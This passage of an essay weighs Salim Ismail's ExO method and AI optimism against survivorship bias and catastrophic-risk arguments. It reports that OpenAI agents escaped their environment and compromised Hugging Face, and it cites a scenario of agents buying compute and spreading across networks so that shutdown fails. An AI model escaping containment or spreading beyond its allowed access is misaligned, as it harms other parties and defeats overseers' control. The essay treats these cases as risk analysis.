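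OpenExO sells the ExO method to companies and governments. SU's failure to become an ExO would matter less if the method had worked elsewhere, but the original study of 150 start-ups included no failed companies for comparison.

An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose 1,000 start-ups open in the same year, and 800 of them rely on a crowd of outside contributors, a practice Ismail recommends. After five years, 48 of the 1,000 have grown very fast.

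| | Use a crowd | Do not use a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups founded | 800 | 200 |
| Grew very fast | 32 | 16 |
| Success rate | 4% | 8% |

In this example, companies that used a crowd were half as likely to succeed as those that did not. Two thirds of the 48 winners used one only because the practice was even more common among all start-ups. A researcher who studies only the winners may conclude that using a crowd helps a company grow, and cannot discover the mistake without the top row, which such a study leaves out.

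The full table would still not prove that crowds hurt growth. Founders with weaker products might turn to crowds more often, in which case the products would explain the difference. Growth can also affect the use of crowds, since a company that is already growing quickly finds it easier to attract outside contributors. A good test would choose similar companies, have some adopt the method, and compare them all several years later, including those that closed.

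The 2014 book's own examples hint at what its sample left out. Its showcase companies included Quirky, which developed household products from the public's ideas, and Local Motors, which designed vehicles with an online community. Quirky filed for bankruptcy in 2015, less than a year after the book appeared, and Local Motors closed in 2022. Airbnb and Tesla, also on the list, became enormous. Two failures in a short list of young companies is not a bad record, but it shows that a company can have the traits and a large advantage on some measure, such as Quirky's fast product development, and still fail.

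Ismail does have better evidence than the original sample. In 2014, his team scored the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, on ExO traits. *Exponential Organizations 2.0* (2023), which he wrote with Diamandis and Michael Malone, reports that over the next seven years the ten highest-scoring companies returned about 40 times as much to shareholders as the ten lowest. Because the team scored the companies before measuring their returns, the comparison avoids the problem of studying only winners.

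Even so, the result is weak evidence that the method causes success. A ranking that rewards the use of data, algorithms and online communities will tend to favour technology companies, whose shares did extremely well in those years for many reasons. The figure of 40 is also sensitive to small changes in the returns of the bottom ten. If the top ten returned 200 percent and the bottom ten 5 percent, the ratio would be 40, but if the bottom ten had returned 10 percent, it would be 20. The people who ran the comparison also sell the method. No independent study appears to have followed companies that adopted it alongside similar companies that did not.

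### What SU's troubles prove

None of this refutes Ismail's forecasts. SU's leadership and layoffs do not affect the price of solar panels, and a badly managed company can teach something true. An allegation of assault is serious for the people involved and for the institution, but it has no bearing on how fast AI improves.

SU's business model affects how much weight its speakers' forecasts deserve. An executive who expects change to be slow has little reason to spend $14,000 on a week of lectures about it. At the course The Daily Beast attended, Diamandis told the audience that everyone's core business would eventually go to zero. In the same lecture he mentioned a new medical venture he was involved in, which charged $25,000 for eight hours at its clinic, and several people in the audience expressed interest. Diamandis may have believed his forecast, but he also had good commercial reasons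 to make it.

A speaker's incentives can make his forecast useless as evidence, but they don't make it less likely to be true than it was before he spoke. Suppose a listener gives a forecast a 50 percent chance of being right, and the speaker would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it should raise her estimate to 75 percent. If his income would lead him to make it 90 percent of the time either way, her estimate should stay at 50 percent, and she would have to rely on measurements from people who are not selling the course.

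SU's history counts more heavily against the ExO method, because the method is a claim about how to run organizations. SU had ready access to the method's lead author, and his co-author on the second edition was a founder of the company. If Ismail replies that SU never really tried the method, or that its own "immune system" rejected it, his clients should ask why they would succeed where his colleagues did not. Neither SU's history nor Airbnb's success can settle whether the method works. OpenExO could do much to settle it by publishing what happened to every client it has advised, including the ones that failed.

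## Whether the optimism underrates catastrophic risk from AI

AI safety researchers worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of civilization-wide harm, up to human extinction. Such harm would be far greater than the damage done by a missed forecast or an overpriced course. Ismail also warns of danger, but he expects it mostly from frightened people and failing institutions, and much less from AI itself.

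### Fear, Hollywood and failing institutions

In his April 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Ismail traced fear of new technology to evolution and said he would cut out everyone's amygdala if he could. He argued that people still pay ten times more attention to bad news because, ten thousand years ago, missing it could be fatal, whereas missing good news meant losing some fruit. He said Hollywood exploits this tendency with films like *The Terminator*.

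His example is the driverless car, which people want to ban until it is safe, even though drunk drivers already kill people. He is probably right. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November 2026. Fear can also be dangerous. In April 2026, Moonshots (2026) discussed a firebomb attack on the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

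Ismail's account of evolution also supports caution. Suppose that being eaten is 10,000 times as bad as running from a noise in the bushes. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 10,000, so nearly all of a sensible person's runs will be false alarms. Ismail replies, correctly, that lions no longer threaten most people, but AI may be one of the few modern things that could cause a loss large enough to justify the old reflex.

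His remarks on institutions come closer to the safety researchers' concerns. He quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's line that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology, and said that all the problems arise in the gaps between them. His father had told him that people are apes with tools who kill each other with ever more powerful weapons. In a debate hosted by Diamandis (2025), *AGI Is Here You Just Don’t Realize It Yet*, Ismail and Mo Gawdat agreed that the danger lies in the gap between what AI can do and how far people have put it to use.

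On that view, the danger should shrink as AI spreads through the economy. Many safety researchers expect it to grow, because they doubt that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. When Ismail described the dangerous decade in April, he talked about war, jobs and government, but not alignment. That may be partly because of the questions he was asked, since Moonshots had discussed AI safety in January.

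### How far the accelerationist label fits

Ismail can sound like an accelerationist, someone who thinks technology, AI above all, should be developed faster and with few restraints. In April, while advising companies on strategy, he said that being "cautious and safe" is gone and that leaders must get rid of anybody who slows them down. It would be unfair to quote this as if he meant AI safety. He also joked that only people under 25 can program OpenClaw, an AI agent, because everyone older is "too safety oriented".

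Ismail favours regulatory sandboxes, such as Dubai's free zones, where people can try something in a limited area without the usual rules, and governments can adopt it more widely if it works. He also expects humanoid robots to take longer than Elon Musk expects, because of liability and rare situations they cannot handle, and he wants to keep digital devices away from children.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (not Geoff Nielson, who interviewed Ismail) uses a narrower test in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). His "accels" are people who want faster work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and who deny or minimise the risk that it could end humanity. Ismail does not fit this description well, since he thinks nobody can define even AGI. But an AI system that can break into computers or help someone make a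 weapon is dangerous whether or not anyone can define AGI.

Ismail is therefore an accelerationist about companies adopting AI, but there is much less evidence that he also wants laboratories to build more powerful systems faster.

### Why a good record is weak reassurance

The safety argument is directed at views like Ismail's rather than at him personally. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, starts from the fact that a deeper understanding of nature gives people more power both to help and to harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons. If AI speeds up discovery as much as Ismail hopes, it will speed up dangerous discoveries too. Nielsen is worried that small teams can now afford tools that only governments once had, a change that delights Ismail.

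Nielsen argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without rebelling against people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse and killed dozens of people, but it lacked the competence to do more. An obedient AI could supply that competence. Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but other people can remove the training or build systems without it. Mocking the robot rebellion in *The Terminator* therefore doesn't address most of Nielsen's argument.

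An optimist can answer that people have become far more powerful over the past four centuries and also much safer. Nielsen accepts this and credits better institutions and norms. But a good safety record can't rule out a small risk of catastrophe from each new technology. If people had introduced 100 technologies, each with the same independent risk *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is just under 3 percent, so 100 technologies without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 3 percent per technology.

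| Risk from each technology | Chance that 100 cause no catastrophe | Average deaths from the next, if a catastrophe would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 8 million |
| 1% | 37% | 80 million |
| 3% | 5% | 240 million |

A record with no catastrophes would be unsurprising at the risk level in either of the first two rows, although one risk is ten times the other. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 technologies without a catastrophe. The calculation also applies to the next technology only if it resembles the earlier ones. A driverless car does one job, but AI laboratories are trying to build systems that can do almost any job, including designing their successors.

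In *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, an episode of Into the Impossible, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave another reason to distrust the record. The host, Brian Keating, pointed out that the world had lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years without the predicted apocalypse. Yampolskiy replied that the world had come very close at least twice and had been lucky. Extinction leaves no survivors to record it, so any civilization that looks back will find that it has avoided extinction.

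The Moonshots episode *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech* (2024), with Ismail and Diamandis, described AI combined with biotechnology as the most dangerous mix. It offered the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for gene splicing, as a model of self-regulation, and cited 40 years since then without a major biotech accident. But 40 years without an accident are compatible with a risk of about 7 percent a year, which would make an accident in the next decade slightly more likely than not.

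Asilomar is also an odd model for opponents of a pause, because it began with one. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. The worst fears proved exaggerated, and regulators later relaxed the rules. The pause did little harm, but it involved few laboratories and little money was at stake.

### Errors, races and slow institutions

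Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* opposed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt, arguing that people advance by trial and error. Cars became safer that way. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can correct them, as Waymo can by recalling its vehicles.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said in a June 2026 interview, summarised by Reed, that a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how that could happen. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he imagines AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Turning off one copy of such an agent would not stop the others.

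Competition makes it harder to be careful. Gawdat, in his own interview with Info-Tech Research Group, called the present situation an arms race for intelligence supremacy. Ismail tells companies that they will either disrupt or be disrupted. That may be good advice for a retailer, but if every AI laboratory followed it, none would delay a model for another month of safety tests, even if waiting together would make them all safer.

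Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply is that institutions adapt as problems appear, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ismail cannot easily use this reply, because he thinks those institutions are dissolving. He says Colorado once took two years to approve a wind turbine. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete grows almost 50-fold in two years.

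Ismail would answer that technology can speed up institutions too. He says that after an applicant put Colorado's power lines and other obstacles on a digital map, approval took 30 seconds. But Colorado already knew what to check for, and there is no agreed list of checks that would show a powerful AI system to be safe.

### Losing control of AI systems

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. His technique made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. Nielsen argues that it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and so helped set off a race toward superintelligence. The race might have started anyway, but Nielsen thinks even work meant to make AI safe can bring the danger closer.

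Warnings about losing control of AI are hard to test, as Nielsen acknowledges. People today can describe in detail only the paths to disaster that don't take superhuman intelligence to find, so nobody can test the most worrying paths.

An AI developer has already lost control of its systems on a small scale. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had then paused some work on its most advanced models.

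The escape is also a warning for the kind of company Ismail recommends, in which agents do most of the work and people handle exceptions. He says that once agents improve their own workflows, people can "sit back and do very little". An ordinary company's agents may be less capable than the ones OpenAI was working on, but its staff would know much less about how to contain them. Ismail is also excited that when one surgical robot learns an operation, all the others will know it, but a mistake could spread among them just as quickly.

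OpenAI paused some of its work only after its agents had compromised another company. An optimist can fairly point out that nothing close to a catastrophe followed, and that a leading laboratory was willing to pause at all. But this was trial and error again, which would be no use against an irreversible failure.

### What a delay would cost

If AI leads to better medicine, people it could have saved will die during any delay. Ismail told Info-Tech that doctors diagnose correctly 74 percent of the time, doctors with AI 76 percent, and AI alone 88 percent. His figures resemble the results of a 2024 trial that scored reasoning on written cases, so they probably do not show how often doctors misdiagnose real patients, but the potential benefit is still large.

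About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

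These thresholds are low, but a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least that much, and a year in which laboratories simply waited might not lower it at all. However, a delay may do less harm than the calculation assumes. Irving argues that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if laboratories stopped training new ones. Hospitals could keep adopting the AI that Ismail praises during such a pause.

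Enforcement is a harder problem. A Treasury official quoted by Axios said that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Governments could try to limit the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ismail also expects city-states to replace nation states, which would mean that many more governments had to agree.

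Irving is more hopeful and thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI development substantially. Some people inside the companies want to try. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as asking the industry for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ball, who signed an open letter on the subject, as wanting only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Proposals like these fall between full speed and a permanent ban.

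Optimists also point to false alarms, such as the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug, which Nielsen says sceptics often cite. Y2K is an ambiguous example because programmers spent years fixing the bug before it could do much harm. Experts have also wrongly dismissed dangerous technologies. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser in the Second World War, said, for example, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Even if nine in ten alarms about technology are false, a one in ten chance that the next is real is far too high if the harm would be permanent.

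### Disagreement on Ismail's own podcast

Emad Mostaque, a fellow *Moonshots* panellist and the former head of Stability AI, shares much of Ismail's excitement about AI but puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 50 percent. In April 2026, Liron Shapira reported in *Doom Debates!* that Mostaque thought people had less than 1,000 days to get their act together, or until about January 2029. Mostaque released a powerful AI image generator to the public for free, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who fears new technology.

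However, he told *Into the Impossible* that his number was a coin toss and a shorthand for how worried he is. Keating objected that such estimates are poorly defined, and Yampolskiy agreed that people use different definitions, from human extinction to the collapse of civilization. Safety researchers disagree widely. David Dalrymple, who until recently directed a British programme on safe AI, has lowered his estimate to 5 percent, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

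Mostaque says he would press a button to pause all training of the most advanced models forever. He signed the 2023 letter but no longer sees how anyone could carry out a pause, because models that need less computing power than the proposed limits are already dangerous. He now focuses on standards and defences. This puts him closer to Ismail in practice than their views of the danger suggest, since both expect AI to keep advancing and want to prepare people for it. But Ismail prepares people by training them to reorganize companies, which would do little to stop an AI system that its developers could not control.
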